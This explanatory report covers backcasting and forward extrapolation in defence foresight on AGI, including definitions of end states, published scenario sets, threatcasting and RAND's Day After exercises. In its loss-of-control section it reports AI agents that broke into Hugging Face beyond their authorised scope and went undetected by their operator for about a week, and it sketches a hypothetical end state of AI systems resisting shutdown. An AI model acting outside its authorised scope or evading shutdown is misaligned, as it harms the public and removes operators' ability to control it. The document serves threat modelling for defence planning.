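# Backcasting from AGI End States and Forward Extrapolation in Defence Foresight

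## What backcasting and forward extrapolation are, and why defence analysts use both

Backcasting and forward extrapolation are two methods of foresight, the organised study of possible futures and of what to do about them. In backcasting, analysts choose a future outcome, then work backward to the events and decisions that could lead to it from today. In forward extrapolation, they start from measured trends or present conditions and project them forward step by step. Defence analysts now apply both methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the definition.

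Backcasting and forward extrapolation take different approaches to a question such as whether a frontier AI laboratory (a company that builds the most capable AI models) could be under government control by 2030.

An analyst working forward starts from what the US government is doing now. In late September 2026, the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The task force has 120 days to report to the president. Its charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, according to Hindustan Times in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure,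 according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If these trends continue to 2030, the most likely result is a company that is more closely supervised and perhaps does some of its work on state-owned machines, but is still controlled by its shareholders.

An analyst working backward begins by supposing that on 1 January 2030 a federal official decides what the laboratory trains and who may use it. The analyst then asks what had to be true the year before. The official needed a legal power, from a new statute or an emergency order. Something must have persuaded Congress or a president to create that power, perhaps the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service or an attack by AI agents that their operators could not stop. The official also needed an office with a plan, cleared staff and a secure site from the first day, which implies that preparations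 began by about 2028. These steps give the analyst a list of things to look for in the present. One has already appeared, at least as a proposal. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which the North Carolina congressman offered to the annual defence bill, would have the Defense Department assess the value of running its own centralised project to develop AGI.

These answers are compatible. Analysts extrapolate forward to work out what happens if current trends mostly continue, and they backcast to identify the changes that would lead to a different outcome. Neither method alone gives the probability that the government will control a laboratory in 2030.

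### Origins in energy planning

Backcasting grew out of arguments about energy. In the early 1970s, planners commonly forecast demand by extending past growth, then proposed power stations to meet it. The American physicist Amory Lovins instead started with an energy system that a society might want, one that relied on efficiency and renewable sources, and worked back to the choices that would lead there. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, credited Lovins's "backwards-looking analysis" when he coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and proposed it as a method of policy analysis.

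Eight years later Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*, applied the method to national problems of environment and development, for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. He described backcasting as working out how people can reach a wanted future, without estimating how likely that future is. A forecast of electricity demand fails if demand turns out otherwise, but a backcast can be sound even if its future never arrives, so long as it was right about whether that future was feasible and which policies it would have required.

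*Backcasting* (1998), a paper on strategic planning in companies, adds a second motive: starting from the requirements of the future is supposed to free planners from their beliefs about the present. Its method defines the future by four principles of sustainability and doesn't require a detailed picture of life in a later year. Experiments on judgement give some reason to doubt that starting from the future frees planners in this way.

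Backcasting is linked to defence research through Sweden. Karl Dreborg, who wrote "Essence of Backcasting" (1996), worked at the Swedish defence research establishment, FOA, which later became the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI. The consultancy The Cynefin Co counts his article, which drew on Robinson's work, among the defining articles on the method. The article grew out of research on sustainable development, and backcasting did not begin as a military technique. Swedish defence researchers added the method to the scenario planning they already practised, and FOI has used it for civil as well as military customers.

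Dreborg thought backcasting was worthwhile when several conditions held: a complex problem, a need for major change, dominant trends that are themselves part of the problem, costs that markets leave out, and enough time for deliberate choice. AGI arguably meets all of these except the last. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI to be training more powerful successors on its own as soon as the summer of 2027. Even under slower forecasts, a question about 2030 leaves about three years, whereas Robinson had 20 to 100 in mind. In three years a government can pass a law or change a budget, but it can hardly build a new institution and learn how to run it. A backcast from 2030 therefore has to rely largely on offices and legal powers that already exist or are under discussion.

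### From wanted futures to feared ones

A backcast starts from an imagined future, called its end state. For Lovins and Robinson, this was a future to bring about. Defence analysts usually pick one they fear, such as a rival's lead in AGI or AI systems that escape their operators' control, and trace the path to it so that they can block it. Threatcasting, a workshop method with roots in US Army research, and the Day After exercises of RAND, an American research organisation, both work this way.

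Backcasting from a feared future looks like backcasting from a wanted one, but it demands more. One feasible path is enough to show that a wanted future is attainable, whereas blocking a feared future requires analysts to find either every serious path or a step that all the paths share. Suppose that three independent routes lead to the same bad outcome and each has a 10% chance of getting there. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, about 27%. If a defence backcast stops at the first plausible route and defenders close only that one, the risk falls only to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If all three routes instead depend on the theft of one company's model, preventing the theft closes all of them.

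Defence analysts also have to consider likelihood. Robinson could set it aside because his readers were choosing what to aim for, but a ministry with a fixed budget and a dozen feared futures needs some idea of the odds to decide which to guard against. The odds need not be high for a future to matter. DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports a survey in which dozens of officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. Their answers are opinions that nobody can yet check against a record of similar events. Still, a projection that reports only the most likely course will normally omit an outcome with a 10% chance, whereas a backcast can start from it.

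Preventing one end state may make another more likely. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gives two examples in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would serve an American lead, but it might spur China to race and so make the world less stable. A moratorium would guard against a rogue AI, but it might let China or another country get ahead. Mitre and his co-author, Joel Predd, declined to predict whether AGI would come in a few years, in decades or never. They assumed its arrival and asked which security problems would follow. Backcasting also starts by assuming a future, but it then works back to the causes of that future rather than forward to its consequences.

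Some people may want an end state that others fear. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) presents government control of the laboratories as the remedy, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as the danger. Supporters and opponents could use the same backcast, since the same steps lead to a government takeover, but they would disagree about which steps to encourage.

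This differs from the backward planning that military staffs have done for generations. In doctrine, "end state" means the conditions that will hold once the commander has achieved the objectives, so it is always desired. The staff then count back from it. If a brigade must be across a river by 06:00, and the bridge takes four hours to build and the crossing takes three, the engineers must start by 23:00 the night before. The commander can order every one of these steps, whereas most steps in a backcast from a rival's AGI lead depend on other people, such as foreign ministries, company boards and thieves. A staff also settles on one course of action and refines it, but analysts of a feared future must keep considering several paths, for the reason shown by the arithmetic in an earlier paragraph.

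### The forward tradition and its blind spot

Military forecasting has mostly worked forward from the present. RAND, founded after the Second World War to do research for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds, and used written scenarios to work out chains of events from a hypothetical start. Analysts also plotted measures such as aircraft speed or missile range against time and extended the curve to estimate when an opponent could reach a given value. AI analysts do the same today with METR's time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Defence planners have a practical reason to work this way, because equipment takes years to develop. Gunnar Jervas, who joined FOA in 1976, told Askelin (2005), in *Prognosmakare siktar på nya mål*, that planning groups always contain people who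 want clear answers, so that the countermeasure is ready when the threat becomes real. After nearly thirty years in futures studies, Jervas doubted that scenarios, games and forecasts would make anyone much better at saying anything certain about the future. He thought they were useful because they made people think broadly.

Trend-fitting is weakest when the trend breaks. A discontinuity is a jump in a stated measure that is much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Suppose that some measure of AI capability has doubled every six months, which is a fourfold rise each year. A thirty-two-fold rise in one year would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and on most readings that is a discontinuity. A fivefold rise is too small to count, since it amounts to about fourteen months of progress. The fourfold rise may be alarming, but it isn't a discontinuity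 either, because extrapolation handles fast growth on a steady curve well. Analysts have to choose the measure and set a threshold for "much larger" before the data come in, because otherwise almost any surprise could count as a discontinuity.

A political break, such as a government taking over a laboratory, differs from a capability jump. A takeover does not immediately improve the laboratory's models, and a capability jump can happen without any change in ownership or law. Either may cause the other, since a sudden advance might frighten a government into a takeover, and a takeover might speed research or stall it. But analysts need to treat the two separately, because a capability jump shows up as a departure from a trend, while nationalisation has almost no trend to depart from. The US government has not nationalised any frontier laboratory so far, so extrapolating from that record gives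 a forecast of zero nationalisations.

Political conditions can shift quickly even without a break of that size. In early October 2026 the White House was rejecting calls for broader regulation of AI, and a projection made then would have pointed to more voluntary accords. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The election changed the prospects for AI legislation without any change in AI capabilities, although the president can still veto bills.

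### What defence bodies now have to produce

U.S. law now requires the Department of Defense to conduct foresight about AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a provision of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, orders the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The idea goes back to a bill that Senator Mike Rounds (2025) introduced in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The committee's name no longer mentions AGI, but its duties still include it.

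Congress specifies no method for these duties, but some of them call for forward extrapolation. The committee must analyse the forecast trajectory of technologies that could enable AGI, from today's leading models to brain-inspired computing and new chip designs, and assess where adversaries are heading. Other duties assume an end state. The committee must write policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI and develop options for defending against an adversary's use of them.

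It does not define AGI either. The legal outlet Lawfare notes the omission and gives a common definition of AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. Harrigan's amendment would define AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. A system could plausibly meet Harrigan's definition while most office work still needed people, so two analysts could give different dates for AGI without disagreeing about the technology.

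The committee's findings are due on 31 January 2027 in an unclassified report, which the Department must publish and which may include a classified annex. By the start of December 2026, no report or public account of a meeting had appeared, but the report was not yet due. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Harrigan's amendment, dated June 2026 and aimed at the fiscal 2027 act, would require much more. The Department would have to run scenario exercises and wargames on crises that AGI might cause, write response plans for them, and look for gaps in its own legal authorities and staffing, which is close to backcasting from feared end states. A separate analytical cell would track China's progress and keep a database of its military AI programmes with estimated timelines, which is forward extrapolation. None of this was law in mid-November, when Congress still had to negotiate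 and pass the 2027 act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain.

Officials with duties like these will end up using both methods, whether or not they name them. How far to trust each depends partly on which copes better with sudden jumps in AI progress and which ties analysts more closely to futures they already expected. People who imagine or explain an outcome tend to judge it more probable afterwards, and backcasting requires analysts to do this. It may therefore reinforce their expectations, even though Robinson's successors promoted it as a release from present assumptions.

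## Choosing and defining the end states

Before working backward, analysts have to define each end state precisely enough that two observers with the same records would agree on whether it had happened. "China wins the AI race" is too vague. If Chinese companies sold more AI services abroad in a given year than American companies did, one observer might call it true, while another might call it false because the best model was still American.

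A usable definition names the actor, the threshold the actor must cross, how long the condition must last, the date by which it must begin and the evidence that will settle whether it was met. For example, a Chinese win could be defined as a Chinese developer's best model outscoring every American model on a named test, starting no later than 31 December 2029 and lasting six months, with the scores published by a named outside tester. Observers would have little to argue about, though this may be a poor outcome to study. A simple way to check a draft definition is to have two colleagues apply it separately to the public record of a recent year. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. They should also be free to answer "cannot tell", because laboratories and governments keep much of the evidence secret. If they often give that answer, the evidence clause is probably at fault.

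An end state defined by thresholds joined with "or" can cover very unequal harms. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, counts misuse of AI as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in economic damage or a change of more than 3% in an election outcome. A backcast from "large-scale misuse" could be about any of these. It is also nearly impossible to prove that AI changed an election outcome by that much, since nobody can rerun the vote without the AI.

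Official vocabulary is also poor evidence. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the new term for now means what AI already meant in statute. An analyst who in 2025 had chosen the outcome "the US government announces that it is using superintelligence" might now have to mark it as reached, although no system had changed. The meaning may change again. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a legal definition, which only Congress can adopt. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

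### An AGI lead

An end state that involves an AGI lead needs definitions of both "AGI" and "lead". Published definitions of AGI differ in the range of tasks they require. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires AI to match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Models already on sale may meet the CNAS definition, while a single intellectual task that humans can do and AI cannot would be enough to fail the RAND one.

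The argument over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI shows the result. When OpenAI began releasing the model in September 2026, a headline in the Spanish newspaper Expansión announced that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize, on whose ARC-AGI-3 puzzles Astra had just set a record, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Better test scores can't settle the argument without an agreed pass mark, because the same results can meet a definition that requires "a wide variety of tasks" but fall short of one that requires "any intellectual task". An analyst who starts from "one country has AGI" therefore can't tell whether that end state is still in the future or was reached in September.

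Loose definitions also affect the advice an exercise produces. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have cut short the government's normal processes.

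A study can avoid the argument over what counts as AGI by setting its own threshold. Suppose analysts commission 200 work tasks from 20 office occupations, keep them sealed, and record how well a typical professional does each one. For the study's purposes, a country has AGI when a developer there has a system that matches the professional on 90% of the tasks. It has an AGI lead if no developer in a rival country reaches the same mark within twelve months. The backcast only needs an outcome that people can recognise, so this threshold would work even if critics objected, perhaps rightly, that it isn't really AGI.

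The choice of pass mark can determine whether a country counts as having had an AGI lead. Suppose an American system reaches 90% on 1 March 2029 and a Chinese one on 1 November 2029. With a pass mark of 90%, the gap is eight months, short of the twelve needed for a lead. If the same developers had reached 70% on 1 June 2028 and 1 September 2029, a pass mark of 70% would have given the United States a lead of fifteen months. Analysts have to fix the mark before they know which result it gives. They also need one date by which a lead must start and a later one for confirming it, because nobody can confirm a twelve-month lead that starts on 31 December 2029 until the end of 2030.

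Twelve months is a common choice for the length of the leader's advantage. In one of the RAND scenarios, other countries trail the United States by more than a year in creating AGI and by several years in putting it to use. The Centre for Future Generations defines a "clear front-runner" as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. But the faster progress is, the larger the capability gap a one-year lead produces. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a leader who is a year ahead scores four times as high as the rival, and if it doubles every three months, sixteen times. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. An end state meant to test that expectation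 should specify the capability gap as well as the lead in months.

Even careful studies make mistakes in defining end states. The Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, but later on the same page as at least one year. The second definition makes a narrow lead as long as a clear front-runner's. The centre also records the narrow lead as a yes-or-no variable, with no separate value for China being ahead.

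The analyst must also decide what the leader is ahead in. In the RAND scenario "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads in selling AGI widely and building it into society. An analyst who tracked only which country had the best model might record an American lead in that world. Pavel and colleagues concede that a fast follower might get most of the benefit, and say it is unclear whether technical leadership will bring any geopolitical advantage.

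### A nationalised laboratory

"Nationalisation" covers several degrees of state power over a company. The ladder below separates them by what the government can do without the company's consent.

| Rung | What the government can do | Evidence that a laboratory has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary accord | Ask for safeguards; the company can leave without a legal penalty | A signed text |
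| 2. Mandatory audit | Require outside inspection and punish refusal | A statute or regulation in force |
| 3. Compelled contracts | Order the company to accept government work and put it first | An order that the company could not lawfully refuse |
| 4. Control of models and computing | Decide what the company trains, who may use its models and how it shares out its chips | A directive that overrides the company's managers |
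| 5. Ownership | Appoint the board and keep the profits | A transfer of most voting shares or of the assets |

The earlier backcast started from a future on the fourth rung, in which a federal official decides what a laboratory trains and who may use it. Governments need not move through the rungs in order. An emergency could take a laboratory from the first rung to the fourth in a week, and a government that owned every share in a laboratory might still let its managers run it. For most defence questions control matters more than ownership, so a full definition might read: by 1 January 2030, a federal official has had legal power over training and access at one of the three most capable US laboratories for 90 consecutive days and has used that power at least once, as a published order or a court filing shows. The 90-day requirement excludes a brief seizure during an emergency, which would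 have different causes.

The White House accord of September 2026 belongs on the first rung. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. First, the companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and are to ensure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

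The accord includes outside audits and board oversight, but it falls short of the second rung because the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord may still have some force because, as Arnold & Porter point out, voluntary commitments can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. It would reach the second rung if Congress wrote the audits into law with a penalty for refusal.

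Without a ladder, very different policies end up under one heading. The Centre for Future Generations says a strategic AI rivalry has begun once the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other. It counts an investment of more than $10 billion, nationalisation or a far-reaching public-private partnership as such a project. The $46 billion the administration has requested for government-owned infrastructure could meet the American half of that test while leaving every laboratory on the first rung. A government could also build its own laboratory without taking over an existing one, as Harrigan's amendment would have the Defense Department consider. The ladder does not cover that case, so it needs a separate end state.

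### A loss-of-control event

Loss of control has already happened if it is defined loosely, as AI systems acting outside their authorised scope when their operators cannot promptly stop them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face meets this definition, since OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only about a week after it ended. Mascellino lists other cases from the same year in which models got into outside systems. Backcasting from this definition would mean investigating a past event, which is a useful but different exercise.

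"Promptly" also needs a defined starting point, because without one, two observers could disagree about the same incident. OpenAI was more than a week late if the count starts when the agents first exceeded their scope, but it may have been quick if the count starts when the operator found out.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines loss of control far more strictly, as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with humanity's collective interests, with human extinction probably following. This did not happen in 2026. People still run governments and armies, and OpenAI could still halt its own training runs. The strict definition is clear in extreme cases, but it is of little use to defence planners because there might be nobody left to respond by the time anyone could confirm the outcome.

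Planners probably want something between the two. One possible end state is that, by 31 December 2029, AI systems interrupt an essential service for at least a million people and keep running for 14 days on computers their developer does not control, after both the developer and a government have tried to shut them down. The evidence would be a national cyber agency's published investigation. This is much more serious than the July break-in, but a government would still have time to recover.

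### Three published sets compared

Analysts usually study several end states together, and the set they choose affects what they can find. Three sets from 2025 show how differently researchers make this choice.

Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative. They drafted scenarios from the literature, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose outcomes for their impact, not their probability, because even a small chance of enormous harm can justify preparation. Each of their eight scenarios pairs a pattern of development, either a tight race among many actors or a lead by one, with one of four "geopolitical end states": the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose it, or development halts. They considered a fifth end state, in which both sides gain on the rest of the world,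 but folded it into the first two. They warn that most interviewees were AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They took their four scenarios partly from other people's writing and used them to organise about 400 research questions. They openly favour one of the four, an internationally coordinated halt. Strictly speaking, the scenarios are strategies rather than end states. The "Light-Touch" scenario resembles the present, so the analyst has to add an outcome before working backward. Their diagram of how one scenario might lead to another also leaves out catastrophic outcomes.

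The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios most systematically. For *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), its team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. After comments from 20 experts, it settled on five scenarios with two endings each, without giving probabilities.

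Much of the selection still depended on judgement. The team excluded every world that combined powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, with no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy. The excluded worlds share two of the nine answers, so this decision removed 2⁷, or 128, of the 512 possible worlds, a quarter of the total.

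| Outcome | Pavel and colleagues (RAND): eight scenarios | Barnett and Scher: four scenarios | Centre for Future Generations: five scenarios, ten endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States clearly ahead | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The New '90s | US National Project | Big AI |
| China close, level or ahead | Cold War 2; Authoritarian Advantage | None | Arms Race |
| Governments lose power to companies, other groups or AI | The Wild Frontier; The AGI Coup | None; a risk within the scenarios | "Silicon Blackmail" ending of Big AI; "Loss of Control" ending |
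| Agreement slows or halts development | The Corked Bottle | Off Switch and Halt | Diplomacy |
| War or threats slow or halt development | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Threat of Sabotage | "Hot War" ending |
| Companies lead under light regulation | No separate scenario | Light-Touch | Big AI |
| Progress stalls for technical reasons | None | None | Plateau |

An American lead and a slowdown, whether by agreement or by force, appear in all three sets. This overlap is weaker support for those outcomes than it looks, because the researchers drew on some of the same people. Barnett and Scher based their national project on stories by the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pavel and colleagues cite both Aschenbrenner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the Centre for Future Generations consulted and borrowed ideas from. Jeff Alstott of RAND is in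 the RAND report's acknowledgements and on the centre's list of experts. The outcomes may recur mainly because a fairly small group was telling these stories in 2024 and 2025.

Nationalisation appears in these sets only in combination with other developments. In The New '90s, the US government takes direct control of AI development and the United States pulls ahead. Barnett and Scher's national project also combines government control with a race for dominance, although they think it could easily fail. None of the sets includes a separate outcome in which a government takeover slows a laboratory's work, for example because the best researchers leave. A defence ministry using any of these sets would have to add that outcome.

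### Signs of a badly chosen set

Well-defined outcomes can still make a bad set, for example if they all share an unstated assumption. Analysts can look for one by denying something they take for granted and checking which outcomes could still occur. A study that covered only an AGI lead, a nationalised laboratory and a loss-of-control event would be less useful if AI progress stalled in 2027, since all three more or less depend on continued progress. Pavel and colleagues state their assumption that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so a reader who doubts it knows what to discount.

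Another sign is that none of the outcomes is dull. Of the three sets, only the Centre for Future Generations' has a plainly dull one, an ending of Plateau called "A bright winter", in which investors lose interest and AI becomes an ordinary tool. Even so, the Centre's *The future of AI* claims that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". A dull outcome gives planners something to compare against. If a programme is useful only in the dramatic futures, they can ask how likely those are before buying it. When every outcome is a crisis, almost any precaution looks worthwhile.

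The sponsor's existing worry may also turn up in every outcome. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high or middling in every scenario except the halt they recommend. These ratings could be right, but they rest on Barnett and Scher's own analysis, and readers could have guessed the pattern from the institute's stated concerns. Pavel and colleagues sort nearly all their outcomes by what happens to American power, a question several of them had already asked in *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023). A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists among its risks the relative decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly, a natural worry for a middle-sized power. A study team can test its own set of outcomes by removing the titles and asking an outsider to guess who paid for the study. If the guess is right, the team should replace at least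 one outcome with something the sponsor would welcome or had never thought about.

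## Working backward from an end state to the present

A backward chain begins with the full definition of the end state, because its deadline and evidence clause fix the dates of everything earlier. In order, the work is:

1. Fix the end state and the last day on which it could begin and still count.
2. Ask what had to be true just before that day, and write the answer as a condition that somebody could check, with a latest date.
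3. Ask the same about that condition, and continue until the answer is something that already exists.
4. Mark the gates, which are actions that defenders control and that could prevent the end state, soften it or help people recover. Mark the flags too, which are events that defenders don't control and that signal movement toward it.
5. Date both. A gate needs a start date as well as a finish date, since it may take years to build.
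6. Put the chain away and build another that reaches the same end state with as few of the same steps as possible.

"Just before" should mean weeks or months. A team that jumps from a government takeover in 2030 to a new president in 2029 can miss the lawsuit that the company would file in between, and that lawsuit might stop the takeover. The second chain is worth building even when time is short, because in the earlier example of three independent routes, closing only one of them lowered the risk from 27% to just 19%.

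### Threatcasting

The terms "gate" and "flag" come from threatcasting, a method that researchers at Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point run together. Vanatta and Johnson's *Threatcasting* (2018) describes the method's four phases and illustrates them with a workshop on AI. The workshop brought 47 people together on 1 and 2 May 2017 and produced 22 imagined futures, according to the Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017).

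In the opening phase, experts each talk for 10 to 15 minutes about where their fields are heading. Participants in groups of three or four then list the important points, mark each as good or bad news, and suggest what to do about it. The 2017 workshop had six talks, and participants took 10 to 20 points from each.

Next, each group builds a future ten years ahead. Vanatta and Johnson prefer ten years because most administrations, bosses and current projects will be gone by then, which makes it easier for participants to set them aside. A much longer horizon would produce only science fiction. The group takes one point from each talk and imagines a particular person, in a particular place, whom the threat affects. It then takes the attacker's perspective and asks what obstacles the attacker faces and what technology, training and partners the attack would need. Moderators move between groups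 and challenge anything implausible.

The groups choose their points by rolling a 20-sided die. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017), the full account of the workshop, explains that people left to choose often pick "easy" points that fit the future they already expect. The six lists had 19, 15, 10, 15, 11 and 20 entries, which allows about 9.4 million combinations, so few participants can have had a story already in mind for the one they rolled. Some worksheets also had a roll for the attacker, with an even number for a criminal organisation and an odd one for a state-sponsored group.

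Dice can't make up for what the lists leave out, since a roll only selects something that a speaker mentioned and a participant wrote down. Groups can also ignore what they roll. One group rolled a society of separatists who reject AI, but the separatists play no part in the group's story as Vanatta and Johnson retell it.

In the backward phase, each group starts from its finished story, lists gates and flags, and then sets objectives for the next four years and the four after that. Groups usually build a future and work back from it three or four times, rolling again each time. The backward phase is looser than the six steps above because the worksheets don't require a dated sequence of events leading to the threat. A group can therefore produce a sensible list of precautions without working out how the threat came about.

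In the last phase, researchers look for patterns across all the futures. After the 2017 workshop, four of them spent 30 days reading the worksheets without sharing their thoughts, so that no dominant personality could steer the others. They then met for a day, argued over how to group their findings and settled on three main threats. But all four had read the same worksheets, which were based on the same six talks, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a threat than agreement among four separate studies would be.

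### The robot army of 2027

Vanatta and Johnson follow one group's story through the phases. Gill, a technology billionaire, leads a team of American researchers building an AI system that distributes electricity efficiently in cities. A childhood friend, now president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades him to move the team there. When the system comes online in 2027, the researchers discover that the host government is using it to direct an army of robots against a neighbouring country's power grid. The friend had been passing the technology to the government. The team asks the United States for help, and the host country invades a second neighbour.

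The group then worked backward and proposed three gates and three flags. The table contains an assessment of each as written and a suggested version that somebody could act on or observe.

| The group's proposal | Usable as written? | A more usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: learn which AI research has military uses, and warn the researchers | Partly; the group gave government the lead, with support from universities and industry, but named no office | The Commerce Department reviews any plan to move a team working on AI for power grids abroad, before the team leaves |
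| Gate: call on countries to secure their infrastructure and add backups | Partly; backups would limit the damage, but a call obliges nobody | Grid operators show each year that they can run for 72 hours under manual control |
| Gate: make AI research an open, collective effort | No; it could help the attacker | None |
| Flag: economic incentives speed up AI development | No; this was already happening in 2017 | Spending on AI for power grids doubles within a year |
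| Flag: private companies match states in space and cyber operations | No; observers could not agree on when it happened | A government publicly blames a company for a cyberattack on a state |
| Flag: the host has plenty of money but little technology or regional influence | No; this is a standing condition | The host hires a foreign AI team and orders 1,000 robots within two years |

The group had already found better material when it took the attacker's side. It saw that the main barrier was the host country's lack of AI and robotics experts, which forced the host to bring in Gill's team. The host also needed a manufacturer willing to build the robots without raising suspicion. The attack depended on both steps, but none of the gates blocks the manufacturer, and only the warning to researchers addresses the team's move. Open research might even have given the host the expertise it lacked.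 Vanatta and Johnson call that gate aspirational. They also say that groups usually make only a first attempt at gates and flags, and that more emerge during later discussion and synthesis.

Other groups were more specific. Johnson and colleagues reproduce worksheets with a column for the "responsible party". One group, worried about malicious code in payment chips implanted in people's bodies, wanted a rule that shops keep a way to take payment without the chips, such as a cash register, which an inspector could easily check. The same group listed bureaucracy as a flag and made the government responsible for it, although the method counts government among the defenders and flags are supposed to be outside the defenders' control.

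### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's Day After exercises begin with a crisis and end by going back to the time before it. The format dates from a study of nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) describe in *"The Day After..." Study*. More than 200 officials, analysts and journalists took part in at least one of four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Groups of six to 12 acted as advisers to the president. They first dealt with "The Day Of", a critical change in who had nuclear weapons or was threatening to use them, and then "The Day After", when somebody had used one. Finally, they went back months or years to "The Day Before" and considered which policies could have made the crisis less likely or less harmful.

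The researchers considered a two-sided game, with one team playing the new nuclear power, but rejected it partly because each game might develop differently, making the groups' choices hard to compare. With a fixed crisis, differences between groups reflect the people in them more than chance events during play. The drawback is that the organisers write the path to the crisis, so players cannot discover another one.

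RAND used the format again in 1995 for information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports six runs of a scenario in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and the conflict reaches computer networks in the United States. The Day After AGI series began about three decades later. By autumn 2025, its organisers had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per exercise. The series has continued since, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants.

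*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AGI exercises work. Ten to 16 players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, with no preparation required. In most versions they play senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In a second turn, the crisis usually gets worse. They finish by reviewing their first response.

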